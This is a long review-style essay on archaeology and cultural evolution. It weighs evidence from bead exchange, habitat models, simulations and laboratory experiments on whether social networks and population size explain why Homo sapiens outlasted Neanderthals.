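Nearly 80% of the beads could not have come from ostriches living near the sites, according to the University of Michigan's *Stone-age ‘likes’* (2020). Science News' *An ancient social safety net in Africa was built on beads* reports that some came from more than 100 kilometers away and others from more than 300. The oldest beads are about 33,000 years old, and the single oldest has one of the most foreign strontium values in the sample. Stewart and colleagues argue that the beads came from beyond the macroband, the wider community within which people usually married, and from groups in the drier interior, where water was scarcer. By the arithmetic, such distant partners would be useful because they lived in a different environment and had different bad years.

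The strontium shows where the ostrich lived, but not how many people handled the shell on its way to Lesotho or whether they owed each other anything. Stewart's team acknowledges that it cannot say whether the exchange worked like hxaro, and whatever people gave in return has probably rotted away. Nick Barton, an archaeologist at Oxford who took no part in the research, finds long-distance transport "highly plausible" but wonders whether the shell came from near the east coast. If it did, the beads would be weaker evidence for ties with people in the dry interior.

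Miller and Wang (2021), in *Ostrich eggshell beads reveal 50,000-year-old social network in Africa*, looked further back in time by comparing measurements of 1,516 beads from 31 sites in eastern and southern Africa. Between 50,000 and 33,000 years ago, beads from the two regions had similar diameters, averaging about 6.9 millimeters in the east and 6.7 in the south, although the regions are more than 3,000 kilometers apart. Southern beads then almost disappear until about 19,000 years ago, when a smaller style appears, averaging 4.5 millimeters. Miller and Wang infer that a network connected the regions and broke down around 33,000 years ago, perhaps partly because heavier rains flooded the Zambezi basin between them.

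The early period matters most for the comparison with Neanderthals because it includes their last 10,000 years, but it also has the least evidence. Only 14 southern beads date from it, and 12 come from one site, Border Cave, on the side of southern Africa closer to eastern Africa. Those beads range from 4.3 to 8.1 millimeters, so their average is little evidence for or against a shared standard. A test for a difference between the regions fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052), but there may be a real difference that the sample was too small to establish. None of the three southern sites has signs of bead-making in this period, so the beads may have arrived ready-made. That would still imply contact, though perhaps only between Border Cave and its neighbors to the north rather than across the continent.

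The gap in the southern record fits poorly with the insurance view, because the beads vanish during the coldest and least productive part of the last 50,000 years, when help from distant partners should have been most valuable. Miller and Wang suggest that people were living in smaller, disconnected groups and that making beads was not worth the effort. People may instead have kept their ties and marked them with gifts that have not survived. Stewart and colleagues describe exchange as persisting for more than 33,000 years in southern Africa, but 27 beads spread over so long a period can hardly rule out interruptions lasting thousands of years.

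The African finds suggest that *Homo sapiens* had ties across hundreds of kilometers by 33,000 years ago, and possibly before 40,000 years ago. They provide no comparison with Neanderthals, who never lived in Africa. European ornaments are more useful for that comparison.

### Core areas in Ice Age Europe

Burke and colleagues' habitat maps cover Europe from 60,000 to 35,000 years ago and show weaker connections between the best Neanderthal areas. The researchers made the maps to test several explanations for the replacement of Neanderthals, including climate change, shifting habitats, demography and competition.

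The researchers adapted their method from conservation biology, where ecologists use sightings of an animal to estimate where else it could live. St-Cyr-Leroux explains in the university's account of the work that they used archaeological sites in place of sightings. They combined the sites with data on geography and climate variability to estimate how suitable each part of Europe was for each population. They then identified core areas, which had to be connected to other core areas and be large and productive enough to support a stable population. They set the scale using the roughly 2,500 square kilometers that a recent forager group uses in a year. At that scale, a partner 200 kilometers away, at the outer edge of the hxaro range, would be about four territories away.

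The resulting map, reproduced by ScienceAlert, shows the links between core areas under four models, two for each population. The Neanderthal areas fell into a western and an eastern group. Their links were weakest in central and eastern Europe and stronger in Iberia, which Burke thinks may have helped Neanderthals there survive longer. Rapid, unpredictable swings in climate affected both populations more than steady changes in temperature or rainfall did. This fits the insurance argument, since a sudden change leaves a group too little time to adjust its habits, so it needs somewhere else to go.

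Ancient Origins' *Study Rules Out Climate and Competition as Sole Causes of Neanderthal Extinction* adds that suitable Neanderthal habitat persisted across Europe. If so, habitat loss alone does not explain their extinction. Burke does not claim that poor connections alone explain it either, and suggests that isolation mattered more in the east, while in the west the arrival of *Homo sapiens* put extra pressure on already vulnerable populations.

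Because the links on the map are inferences from habitat and not records of contact, the choice of inputs matters in several ways:

- Archaeologists know of sites only where sediments have preserved them and someone has dug. If Neanderthal sites in eastern Europe are underrepresented, the models will underestimate how much of the region suited Neanderthals, and the links there will look weaker than they were.
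- The territory size comes from recent *Homo sapiens*. If Neanderthals lived in smaller groups or needed more land to feed each person, the minimum size for one of their core areas would be different.
- Cause and effect may run the other way. People with reliable friends elsewhere can afford to settle in riskier country. Their sites will then turn up in more kinds of places, and a habitat model will count more of Europe as suitable and connected for them.

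Because of the last problem, the map could match the network view even if habitat had nothing to do with the difference between the populations. Burke herself points out that Neanderthal groups also had contact with each other, as the movement of materials shows. DNA is a partly independent check. Archaeology's *Genomes of Europe's Last Neanderthals Analyzed* reports that researchers interpret recently sequenced late Neanderthal genomes as evidence of interconnected communities.

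### How the loss of groups erases culture

When a band dies out, its knowledge may be lost. In *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity*, Premo and Kuhn (2010) investigated whether local groups died out too often for new habits to last, which could explain why stone tools changed so little for hundreds of thousands of years. Other researchers had suggested that the toolmakers were unable to innovate or that they copied the majority too rigidly.

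Their simulation has 100 groups of 25 people on a ten-by-ten grid. A whole number represents each person's version of some cultural trait, such as a way of preparing stone. Every generation goes through the same steps:

1. Each group dies out with probability *e*. Half the members of a neighboring group move into the empty square.
2. Each group gets 25 new members, each of whom copies the trait of a randomly chosen adult in the same group.
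3. Now and then a learner makes a mistake and ends up one number higher or lower than the person copied. The researchers treat mistakes and inventions as the same thing.

When a group dies out, its accumulated differences are lost and a copy of its neighbor's culture replaces its own. At *e* = 0.1, an average of ten of the 100 groups die out each generation, and a given group has about a 0.5% chance of lasting 50 generations. At *e* = 0.01, that chance is about 61%. When extinction is frequent, all living groups soon have cultures descended from those of a few earlier groups.

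More frequent group extinctions reduced the number of different traits in the population, made groups more alike and slowed long-term change. To measure the slowing, the researchers started everyone with a trait value of zero and recorded how far the most common trait in any group had moved after 100,000 generations. At the two lowest error rates, frequent extinction slowed change about as much as requiring everyone to copy the majority. People who are neither unintelligent nor inflexible can therefore have a uniform, slow-changing toolkit. The researchers biased the model against this result by letting groups regrow to full size at once, whereas real extinctions would also have reduced the total population.

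Premo and Kuhn give reasons to think that local Neanderthal groups often died out. Neanderthals ate a lot of meat, and predators live at low densities and die out more often than plant-eaters. When the cold returned to northern Eurasia, its inhabitants most likely died out where they were instead of moving long distances to escape. If that is right, partners farther south could have helped them survive, provided that those partners had food to spare.

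The simulation suggests a connection between the insurance argument and the argument about technology. If distant partners kept bands from dying out, they would have lowered the extinction rate, *e*, and the population would have kept more of its inventions without inventing any faster. This is an extrapolation, because people in the model learn only within their own group. Premo and Kuhn therefore did not test whether links between groups prevent extinctions or how they affect what remains afterward. They suggest that above some level of movement between groups, extinctions might even increase diversity and speed up change. They propose estimating that level and comparing it with how far stone traveled.

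The traits in the model are also neutral, so none of them helps anyone survive, whereas a useful trait such as a better spear point might spread to other groups before the group that invented it died out. The frequency of copying errors had a strong effect of its own. Premo and Kuhn accept that this frequency could depend on mental ability, so their result does not rule out a cognitive difference between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. Archaeologists also disagree about how uniform Middle Paleolithic tools were across Eurasia, so there is some doubt about the pattern that the model is meant to explain.

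### What ties cost

A person with 16 partners may have to help any of them when they run short of food. Hosts have to share their food and land, and maintaining the relationships takes gifts and months of visiting. The later history of hxaro suggests that people found these obligations a burden. Wiessner and Huang show that the Ju/'hoansi gave fewer gifts and their networks narrowed once they had wages, pensions and shops. Giving away cash costs the giver as much as it benefits the receiver, unlike sharing meat that would otherwise spoil. Generosity therefore became more expensive at the same time as families gained other ways to get through hard times.

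Foragers should therefore maintain distant ties where they gain more than they lose by it. If Neanderthals had fewer such ties than Homo sapiens, they may have been less able to form them, or they may have lived where local food was more dependable or long journeys were more dangerous. The insurance argument requires only that Neanderthals had fewer distant ties, whether or not they were less sociable by nature.

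Contact can also lead to violence. Wiessner compares the Ju/'hoansi with the Enga of highland Papua New Guinea, whose exchange cycle, the Tee, involved some 40,000 people by the 1930s. War between clans made travel so dangerous that only people with long-established protective networks could travel far, and violence killed four sons of the leaders whose families she recorded. But the Enga were farmers who raised pigs and had land to defend, so their experience may not apply well to thinly spread foragers. Among the Ju/'hoansi, distant ties may have reduced violence. The website Peaceful Societies describes how people who quarrelled could move to separate camps, which is much easier for someone with partners elsewhere.

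Disease is a more fundamental problem because it can undermine the reason a family has distant partners, which is that their bad years are unrelated to its own. If visitors carry an infection from camp to camp, people in places with quite different weather may fall ill in the same season. With five places, a rise in the correlation between them, ρ, from 0 to 0.5 triples the variance, from 0.2σ² to 0.6σ². An infection that runs its course within days would often die out in a band of 25 before anyone left for the next camp, but one that people carry for months without symptoms could travel the full length of a hxaro chain.

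## The view that population size and networks do not explain the difference

The argument that larger, better-connected populations build up more technology rests mostly on mathematical models. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues examined the two most influential models, by Henrich and by Powell and colleagues, in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They concluded that both depend on implausible assumptions about how people learn, and that neither fits the archaeological record it was meant to explain.

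These critics dispute the claim that population size drives technology, and do not address the insurance argument. They are not reviving the idea that Neanderthals were unintelligent. One of them, Wil Roebroeks, co-wrote the review that found no adequate evidence of a gap in ability. Nor do they deny that population size matters for survival. Another, Krist Vaesen, later led the survey in which specialists generally accepted demography as the main cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance.

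### What the models need

The argument from a larger population to more complex tools has four steps:

1. Learners copy the most skilled person, or at least favor skilled people over others.
2. Larger populations therefore gain skill, while small ones lose it.
3. A complex tool is one that is hard to copy.
4. People who lose skill switch to simpler tools, and people who gain skill take up more complex ones.

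Vaesen and colleagues accept that skill can depend on population size if people prefer to copy the best performers. But in their simulations, the link disappears when children copy only a parent of the same sex, because a skilled arrow maker then passes an improvement on to only one or two children. The link also disappears when people copy whatever is most common, since a new technique starts out rare. When people copy at random, the link appears only within a certain range of population sizes.

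This objection applies to contact between groups as well as to population size. People who learn only from their parents will not adopt a visitor's better way of fixing spear points.

Several ethnographic studies suggest that parents are the main teachers in small-scale societies. Others describe people learning from uncles, siblings, distant kin or unrelated adults, depending on the skill and the society. Vaesen and colleagues see no reason in this evidence to assume that any ancient population copied its best performers.

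Critics of the population-size explanation also object to defining complexity as difficulty of copying, because other researchers count a tool's parts or ask how much those parts depend on one another. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* notes that modelers have used several such definitions. The choice matters because Vaesen and colleagues report that when complexity means interdependent parts, population size has an effect only in some conditions.

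The weakest step in Henrich's account may be the last, from a loss of skill to a switch to easier tools. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a group that catches 100 fish a day with nets until an infectious disease kills some of its members. The survivors are less skilled and catch 90. Henrich's account requires them to give up nets for something easier, such as hand lines. But they have fewer people to feed, so 90 fish may be enough, and they could also practice more, store food, trade or eat something else.

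People who gain skill don't always want more complicated tools. Inuit seal hunters tied floats to their harpoons to make it harder for the seal to dive. Beyond some number, extra floats would only have made the harpoon awkward to use.

### How supporters of the models replied

Henrich, Boyd, Powell, Shennan and colleagues replied the same year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They agree that skill cannot accumulate if everyone learns only from a parent, but argue that a little copying of better performers is enough in Henrich's version of the model, which includes both kinds of learning. If the 900 linked learners in the earlier example copy the best performer 5% of the time and a parent otherwise, they gain about 0.02 units of skill per generation instead of 0.38. These gains are slow, but they could add up over the many thousands of generations of the Paleolithic.

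The result is different if copying a parent loses as much skill as copying an expert. Nearly all improvement then has to come from the few learners who seek out the best performer. If only one learner in 20 does so, the population needs roughly 20 times as many learners to keep improving, or about 12,300 instead of 616. At the ratio of people to learners that Henrich used for Tasmania, that means a population of about 60,000. So even if foragers sometimes learned from people other than their parents, how often they did so matters a good deal.

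Henrich and colleagues argue that people regularly learned from others more skilled than their parents. They read the field studies as showing that children first learn from their parents and later switch if they meet someone clearly better. Interviews may miss this second stage. Aka foragers in central Africa said that they had learned most skills from a parent of the same sex, yet boys and young men also learned hunting from great elephant hunters and healing from respected shamans. People in the Congo Basin also tended to name a parent as their teacher, but when the anthropologist Robert Aunger compared the food taboos of parents and their adult children there, they did not match.

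This is reasonably good evidence that foragers learn from people outside the family, but weaker evidence that they choose the most successful people to learn from. Henrich and colleagues admit that some of the studies cannot show that they do.

They also cite a field study that measured α and β, the typical loss in copying and the spread of results, which Henrich's original paper had not done. Bell studied women in Tonga who were learning a weaving technique that islanders had lost after European contact and were reconstructing with the help of a tattered museum specimen. The women's skills followed the lopsided Gumbel curve that Henrich had assumed. Bell's estimates suggest that a group could plausibly lose such a skill if its instructors were not good enough.

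As for the fishing nets, Henrich and colleagues reply that lost knowledge often does more than make a tool slightly worse. People who forget how to make bowstrings have no working bows, and what they know about arrow shafts is of little use. This seems right for tools with several essential parts, but less so for simple ones.

### Population estimates and toolkits

Vaesen and colleagues argue that Powell's group was wrong to test for a critical population density, because in the model skill should rise whenever a population grows. They compared the start of growth with the archaeological dates and found mismatches in sub-Saharan Africa, Australia and much of Asia. The fit was worse with newer genetic estimates, which suggest that Africa's population was shrinking when modern behavior appeared there, between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, and that Europe's was at a historic low when the Upper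 Paleolithic began.

Henrich and colleagues answer that Powell's group never claimed that any population growth, however small, would produce Upper Paleolithic technology. They also argue that isolation can distort genetic estimates of population size. A population divided into isolated groups preserves more genetic variety overall, because different variants survive in different places. Genetic estimates can therefore make it look large, even though isolation should reduce its technology. This is a fair defense against the newer estimates, but it also weakens the original match between density and dates, which relied on genetic estimates too. Powell's group had tried to limit the problem by trusting estimates only from regions where populations seemed well mixed.

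Toolkits from living and recent societies offer a more direct test. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two found the predicted link. Henrich and colleagues object that several of the others reuse much the same data and that one contains no test. They add that a census counts the people in a society, whereas the theory concerns everyone who shares information, including people in neighboring societies. This last objection makes sense, but if it is right, studies of population size provide little evidence for or against the theory unless they also measure contact.

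Specialization could explain why some studies find more complex tools in larger populations. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits among 40 farming and herding groups. This result goes against the position Mark Collard later took as a critic. But larger societies also tend to have specialists, such as blacksmiths, who get more practice at their craft. Specialization could make tools more complex even while it reduces the number of people learning each craft.

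Critics tend to explain differences in foragers' toolkits by environmental risk. People who will starve if a hunt fails have good reason to make elaborate, reliable gear. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology*, argue more broadly against using population size to explain the Paleolithic record. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that, in several surveys of foragers, risk predicts toolkit complexity better than population density does. It also cites a count by Collard's group in which more than two-thirds of tests failed to support the population hypothesis.

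Risk is a less convincing explanation of the difference between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. Both lived through the same unstable climate in Europe, so the climate would have to have affected them differently, perhaps because they hunted different game or settled in different kinds of country. People also cannot adopt an invention they need if nobody within their reach has made it. Henrich and colleagues give the example of prehistoric Texas, where one study attributed changes in stone points to risk even though the bow and arrow had arrived from elsewhere.

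Both sides made concessions. Henrich and colleagues say nobody expects demography to be the only cause, and that clothing and housing vary with latitude for other reasons. They also accept that people can respond to shortages without inventing anything, and that Powell's estimate of the critical density was crude. Vaesen and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted link appears in some studies, that people in Fiji do favor successful models for some skills, and that risk is probably not a universal cause. They expect a combination of factors to explain changes in technology.

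### Tasmania

Tasmania is the best-known example of a population that supposedly lost technology after losing contact with other people. Rising seas separated it from Australia between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich argued that over the following millennia Tasmanians probably lost bone tools, cold-weather clothing, tools with handles, nets, fishing spears, barbed spears, spear-throwers and boomerangs.

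According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artifact on the list that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. They probably stopped about 4,000 years ago, at least 6,000 years after the island was cut off. This delay is a difficulty for Henrich's argument but doesn't refute it, because his model predicts a gradual decline without specifying its speed.

Bone points were also easy to make. People broke a long bone and rubbed the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, all of which were harder to make. They mined ochre and traded or carried it around the island, and they passed on many songs and stories. Henrich's equation predicts that a shrinking pool of learners loses its most difficult skills first, so the survival of these skills counts against his explanation.

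Henrich and colleagues left a full answer on Tasmania to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on one example. But they suggested judging the bone points as part of a set of adaptations. If people used the points to make fitted clothing, for instance, their disappearance could reflect the loss of something much more complicated than a sharpened bone.

The anthropologist Dwight Read had raised a different objection in 2006, arguing that Tasmanian technology was adequate for the conditions in which people lived, so a short list of tools is not evidence of failure. Henrich defended his use of the example. Read replied in *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* that the mathematics was sound but that applying it to foragers' toolkits relied on an invalid assumption, and that data from other foragers plainly contradict the prediction.

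The Tasmanian example is left with one well-established loss and a modest toolkit at the time of European contact. It is unclear how much of the difference from the mainland arose because Tasmanians forgot skills. Some of the missing tools may never have reached the island, or mainlanders may have adopted them after the sea rose. Isolation would then have deprived Tasmanians of other people's inventions without making them worse at making their own tools. That would still support the view that contact matters, but it would be poor evidence for Henrich's account of how skills decay.

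### Whether a difference in thinking came first

Even if *Homo sapiens* had wider networks, those networks may have resulted from some other advantage. In *Neanderthals and Homo sapiens*, Pearce proposes that modern humans were better at keeping track of people they could not see. Foragers who spend months apart must remember where their partners are, what those partners want and whether they are still reliable. Pearce links this ability to the upper parietal lobes, toward the top and back of the brain, which were larger in modern humans than in Neanderthals.

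She estimates that a small difference in band size could have led to a large difference in how many people someone could call on. Some archaeological evidence suggests that Neanderthal bands had up to about 30 people, whereas bands of recent foragers average 37. In forager societies, each wider layer of contacts has about three times as many people as the one inside it, so a difference of seven in the band becomes 21 in a person's own network, 63 in the pool of possible mates and 189 in the tribe. Modern humans could have turned to about five more bands in a crisis than Neanderthals could.

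This calculation compares hearths and living floors with census figures and assumes that Neanderthal society had the same threefold layers. The comparison also depends on the season. Recent forager bands have a median of 14 members when they are most dispersed, close to the 12 to 14 people in most Neanderthal estimates.

Pearce's "conservative hypothesis" is that a busier social life changed the brain, and that these changes then allowed still wider networks, though she does not claim to know whether the social change or the brain change came first. In one experiment, macaques housed with more companions developed more gray matter in regions that handle social information. The monkeys did not choose their companions, so group size must have caused the change. However, the skulls of Neanderthals and modern humans already differed in shape soon after birth, which suggests that at least part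 of the difference in their brains was inherited.

If the inherited difference came first, wide networks could still have helped *Homo sapiens* prevail, but the two populations would not have been equally able. The fossils alone cannot establish that it did come first. The upper parietal lobes are also involved in attention and navigation, so their enlargement may have had nothing to do with maintaining relationships with people who were absent.

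Changes within *Homo sapiens* show that networks can grow or shrink without any change in the brain. Hxaro partnerships among the Ju/'hoansi narrowed within a few decades of the arrival of wages and shops. *The acheulean handaxe* describes a similar problem with the idea that a mental upgrade about 100,000 years ago produced modern behavior, which cannot explain why the early African signs of that behavior vanished and later returned. Pearce's hypothesis can be compatible with this because it concerns the largest network each population could maintain, and people may have had the capacity for wide networks long before they had a reason to build them.

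### What Neanderthals might have done in other conditions

The archaeologist Terry Hopkinson argues that nothing in the Middle Paleolithic record shows an inborn limit on what Neanderthal society could have become. Premo and Kuhn reach a similar conclusion from their simulation of groups dying out. In Hopkinson's account, inventions last when local groups last, and groups last longer when they are larger, more numerous and closer together. Wider territories, well-organized travel and more movement between groups also help. If Neanderthals had lived in these conditions, they might have developed the ornaments, varied tools and rapid change that archaeologists associate with *Homo sapiens*.

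Hopkinson rejects an inborn difference, but networks remain part of his explanation because he counts movement between groups as one of several conditions. If Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups because of the climate or the way they hunted, their lack of contacts was partly a result of those circumstances, and more visiting between groups would have solved only some of their problems.

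Research by Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault on the age of cumulative culture is also relevant to how different the two populations were. In 2024 they compared the steps needed to make stone tools over the past 3.3 million years with a baseline of what individuals can manage without inherited know-how. They estimated the baseline from the tools of other primates and stone-working experiments. Tools became clearly more complex than the baseline only after about 600,000 years ago.

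That date falls before the ancestors of Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* separated, or soon after, depending on the estimate used. If the date is right, Neanderthals probably inherited cumulative culture or developed it early. *Homo sapiens* could still have accumulated knowledge faster, but it would be wrong to explain their success by saying that only they could build on what earlier generations knew.

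### What the disagreement turns on

**Does contact speed up accumulation?** Critics and supporters agree that contact will not build up skill if people learn only from their parents. They disagree about how often real people copy someone more skilled, and whether this improves their tools enough to notice. Experiments can help because researchers control who sees whose work, but the results vary. In *Reply to Martens*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) discuss an experiment in which larger groups did not do better, although they think larger groups might in other conditions. If contact turned out to make little difference to how skill builds up, the technological version of the network view would fail, but the insurance version would not.

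Longer transport of stone and more widely shared ornaments would support the claim that Upper Paleolithic links were wider than Neanderthal ones, particularly at sites from the period when both populations were alive. Gravel-Miguel and Coward explain in *Palaeolithic Social Networks and Behavioural Modernity* why the comparison is difficult. They simulated two populations that were alike except that one made and discarded far fewer decorated objects, and they warn that this scarcity makes a network harder to reconstruct from similar finds. Archaeologists also usually have to group Paleolithic sites into blocks of 1,000 to 3,000 years, so two sites that appear linked may never have been occupied at the same time.

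Signs of close inbreeding among Neanderthals across many regions and periods would suggest that they were often isolated. If such signs are confined to a few places, isolation is a poor general explanation for their disappearance. Isolation long before *Homo sapiens* arrived could have helped cause the population's collapse, but groups that became isolated only in their last few centuries may have lost their neighbors because the population was already collapsing.

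## Does more contact speed up innovation?

Archaeologists cannot easily tell from the Paleolithic record whether contact improves people's tools, because they cannot see who learned from whom. Researchers have therefore turned to students in laboratories, living foragers and the toolkits of recent societies. Their results suggest that contact usually helps people keep and improve a technique they already have, but can hinder innovation when the next advance depends on combining ideas that different groups worked out separately.

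### Larger groups in the laboratory

Two teams published group-size experiments in late 2013, and Nature reported them together as evidence that larger groups are better at maintaining and improving cultural knowledge. In one, Maxime Derex and colleagues asked 366 male students to build virtual arrowheads and fishing nets for points and money. Nets earned more but were harder to make. The students watched demonstrations in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, then worked alone. After each attempt, they could see their group members' scores and study another member's procedure step by step.

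Derex and Mesoudi explain in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* (2020) that larger groups' tools were less likely to get worse, more likely to improve, and more likely to remain varied.

Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues used successive groups of participants, which more closely resembles how generations replace each other. Newcomers learned to use an image-editing program from either one or five people in the previous generation. Over ten generations, those with five teachers became steadily more skilled, while those with one did not improve. A second experiment tested the kind of loss Henrich proposed for Tasmania, starting with experts trained to tie knots. Skill declined faster when each learner had only one teacher. Both experiments varied how many people a learner could watch, so they are better evidence about contact than about population size.

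Andersson and Read (2014) dispute these findings in *Group size and cultural complexity*. They reanalyzed the arrowhead and net data and concluded that larger groups did worse. The answer can depend on how well one expects a larger group to do. Sixteen people make eight times as many attempts as two, so their best tool will probably be better even if nobody learns from anyone else. This advantage leads to further progress only if others copy the best tool.

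In the paper airplane experiment that Fay and colleagues discussed in their reply to Martens, participants watched one, two or four earlier participants make planes, and the planes flew farther over time only when they watched one person. Derex and Mesoudi object that participants had to watch each demonstrator for 90 seconds in a random order, whereas learners in Henrich's model choose the best person to copy. The objection is reasonable, but the result shows that more demonstrators can hinder learning when time is short and learners cannot tell whom to watch.

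A more general objection is that an hour in a laboratory doesn't reproduce the way knowledge is lost between generations. A student can look up a forgotten step, but a forager cannot consult an expert who has died. Derex and Mesoudi point out that some of the experiments used tasks in which people were unlikely to lose knowledge, even though, in the best-known models, large populations help mainly by preventing such losses. If Henrich's equation is right, the small size of the groups may matter less, because going from 2 to 16 learners has the same effect as going from 300 to 2,400.

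### Six students and a virtual medicine

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, kept group size constant and varied who could see whose work. They put 144 students in Montpellier into 24 groups of six. Each student had 72 trials of 25 seconds to develop a remedy for a virtual virus.

A remedy consisted of three ingredients chosen from six, with repeats allowed, which gives 56 possible remedies. The players did not know the scoring rules:

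- Each ingredient had a value of 6, 8 or 10 and belonged to one of two types.
- The score was the sum of the three values, multiplied by 1.5 if the remedy contained two different ingredients or by 2 if all three were different.
- The game halved the score if the remedy mixed the two types.

The best starting remedy therefore used all three ingredients of one type and scored 2 × (6 + 8 + 10) = 48. Making this remedy with one type unlocked a new ingredient, A1, and making it with the other type unlocked B1. A1 let a player find a better remedy and unlock A2, which led to A3. Path B worked the same way. To get past the third level, a player had to combine A3 with B3.

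Two equally good paths become very unequal once a group has moved along one of them. The best remedies on each path score 48, then about 109, then about 188. Suppose a group has reached A2, so everyone can make a remedy worth about 109. A player who wants to find B1 has to go back to the original ingredients, where one remedy in 56 unlocks it and none scores more than 48. Each attempt gives up about 60 points, and the students' pay depended on their total score, so they had little reason to try.

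In the fully connected groups, players saw the remedies of all five other members after every trial. Players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials in almost 70% of cases, so the whole group tended to follow the same path after the first discovery. These groups found their best remedies after an average of 35 trials and made no further progress in the second half of the session.

Each partly connected group consisted of three pairs. For the first 36 trials, players could see only their partner's work. After that, one player at a time visited another pair for three trials, then returned to their original pair for three trials before the next visit began.

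| | Fully connected groups (of 12) | Partly connected groups (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Reached A3 | 6 | 11 |
| Reached B3 | 4 | 8 |
| Reached both | 0 | 7 |

All seven groups that reached both A3 and B3 then combined them. If the two arrangements were equally good, all seven successes would come from the same arrangement in only about one in 220 experiments.

Derex and Boyd describe one successful run. The first pair started on path B, while the second and third pairs started on path A. A visitor from the third pair introduced the first pair to A1, and a member of the first pair then visited the second. After this visit the first pair reached A3 and the second reached B3, so each had both ingredients it needed, and each found A4 independently. The second and third pairs gained nothing from their first visit because they had already made the same discoveries. The third pair remained stuck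 until its second round of contacts. Later, two pairs were using A5 and the third was using B4, so the visits had improved every pair's remedy, but the remedies still differed.

Five partly connected groups failed to find the combination. In three of them, all the pairs happened to take the same path, as one would expect if each pair chose by tossing a coin. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths, but visitors came too early and showed the less successful pairs a better remedy, so those pairs abandoned their own path.

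The fully connected groups were ahead in the short run, so stopping the experiment halfway would have suggested that more contact was better. The result also depends on the game's design. In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, players searched a map for the most valuable spot, and better-connected groups did better. Players could jump anywhere on the map, so a lucky guess could rescue a group that had settled on a poor spot. Derex and Boyd argue that technology is more like their task, because most inventions require earlier ones. This is plausible, but they designed the task to require the combination, so the experiment cannot show how often foragers' tools have advanced by combining separate traditions.

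### Simulated discoveries among the Agta

In *Hunter-gatherer multilevel sociality accelerates cumulative cultural evolution*, Migliano, Battiston and colleagues (2020) adapted the medicine task to the contacts of real foragers. They followed 53 Agta adults in seven forest camps and 37 in three coastal camps in the Philippines. For a month, people wore wireless devices in wristbands or belts. Each device sent a signal every hour, and any other device within three meters stored it. The number of signals stored between two people's devices gave the strength of their tie.

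The devices recorded at least one contact for 35% of all possible pairs in the forest and for 69% on the coast. Contact was more common within camps. In the forest, 59% of possible pairs from the same camp met, compared with 28% of pairs from different camps.

The researchers then simulated the search for medicines 1,000 times on each network, without Agta participants. In each step, the computer picked a person and a partner, with stronger ties more likely to be chosen, and the two combined three medicines. If they discovered a new one, they passed it on, and the run ended when a pair combined the two paths. For comparison, the researchers simulated groups of the same size in which everyone was linked to everyone else. They also ran a version in which people shared discoveries only with close relatives and spouses, because other research had found that foragers mainly pass on knowledge of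 medicinal plants within the family.

| Who learns of a discovery | Average rounds needed, forest | Average rounds needed, coast |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 510 | 699 |
| All recorded contacts of the discoverers | 177 | 517 |
| Only close family among those contacts | 61 | 99 |

The real network was nearly three times as fast as the fully connected one in the forest and about 1.4 times as fast on the coast, where camps were more closely linked. Sharing only with family made the search seven to eight times as fast as sharing with everyone. As in the student experiment, this is because few people keep looking for B1 when everyone hears about A1 at once, whereas different families in a divided network can follow different paths.

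Links between camps then helped combine the paths. In the forest, pairs from different camps made 31% of the first discoveries on path A but 48% of the final combinations. A group spread over several camps was also faster than a single camp of about the same size. The 37 people on the coast needed 99 rounds when they shared only with family, while a single camp of 36 needed 169.

The family-only result is a reason to interpret these speed-ups cautiously. The less people shared, the sooner someone made the final discovery, which would be strange in a real community. Derex and Mesoudi explain that because nobody in the simulation forgets anything, restricting the flow of information is bound to help by keeping ideas diverse. In a real camp, a remedy that only one family knows may disappear when two or three people die. The simulation also stops as soon as one pair finds the best medicine, so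 it doesn't measure whether the medicine reaches sick people in other camps. Nor does being within three meters of someone necessarily mean learning from them.

Forager camps may also not be separate enough to develop different traditions. In *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates*, Hill, Wood and colleagues (2014) interviewed Ache and Hadza foragers from 62 bands. Two randomly chosen adults of the same sex had a 5 to 29% chance per year of various cultural and cooperative interactions. Even at 5%, a pair would interact about once every 20 years on average, and news could travel much faster through other people.

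Separation helps only if groups invent things faster than inventions spread between them. Derex and Boyd therefore expect bands within one language group to be too closely connected to develop very different inventions, and think the benefit more likely comes from contact between language groups. Migliano and colleagues think that families and camps provide enough separation. Both could be right about different kinds of knowledge. Derex and Mesoudi describe research in one forager population where people shared knowledge of medicinal plants mostly with spouses and relatives, but shared other uses of plants more widely. Families may keep different remedies for a long time, while a better spear point probably spreads quickly because everyone on a hunt can see it.

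### Toolkits of islanders, farmers and foragers

Experiments can show that contact is able to affect innovation. Comparisons of real societies test whether population size is related to the tools people had.

In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the marine foraging tools of ten island populations in Oceania. Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Mark Collard and his colleagues have found the same relationship among food producers but not among foragers. In their study of 40 farming and herding groups, the effect of population was independent of the risk of running out of food.

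| Sample | Larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits? |
|---|---|
| 10 island populations in Oceania (Kline and Boyd) | Yes |
| 45 food-producing societies (Collard's group, 2011) | Yes |
| 40 farming and herding groups (Collard's group, 2013) | Yes, independently of risk |
| 34 forager societies (Collard's group, 2011) | No |

This pattern makes the population argument harder to apply to the Paleolithic, since the foragers are the closest match to Paleolithic people. It also fits the surveys of foragers in which environmental risk was the better predictor.

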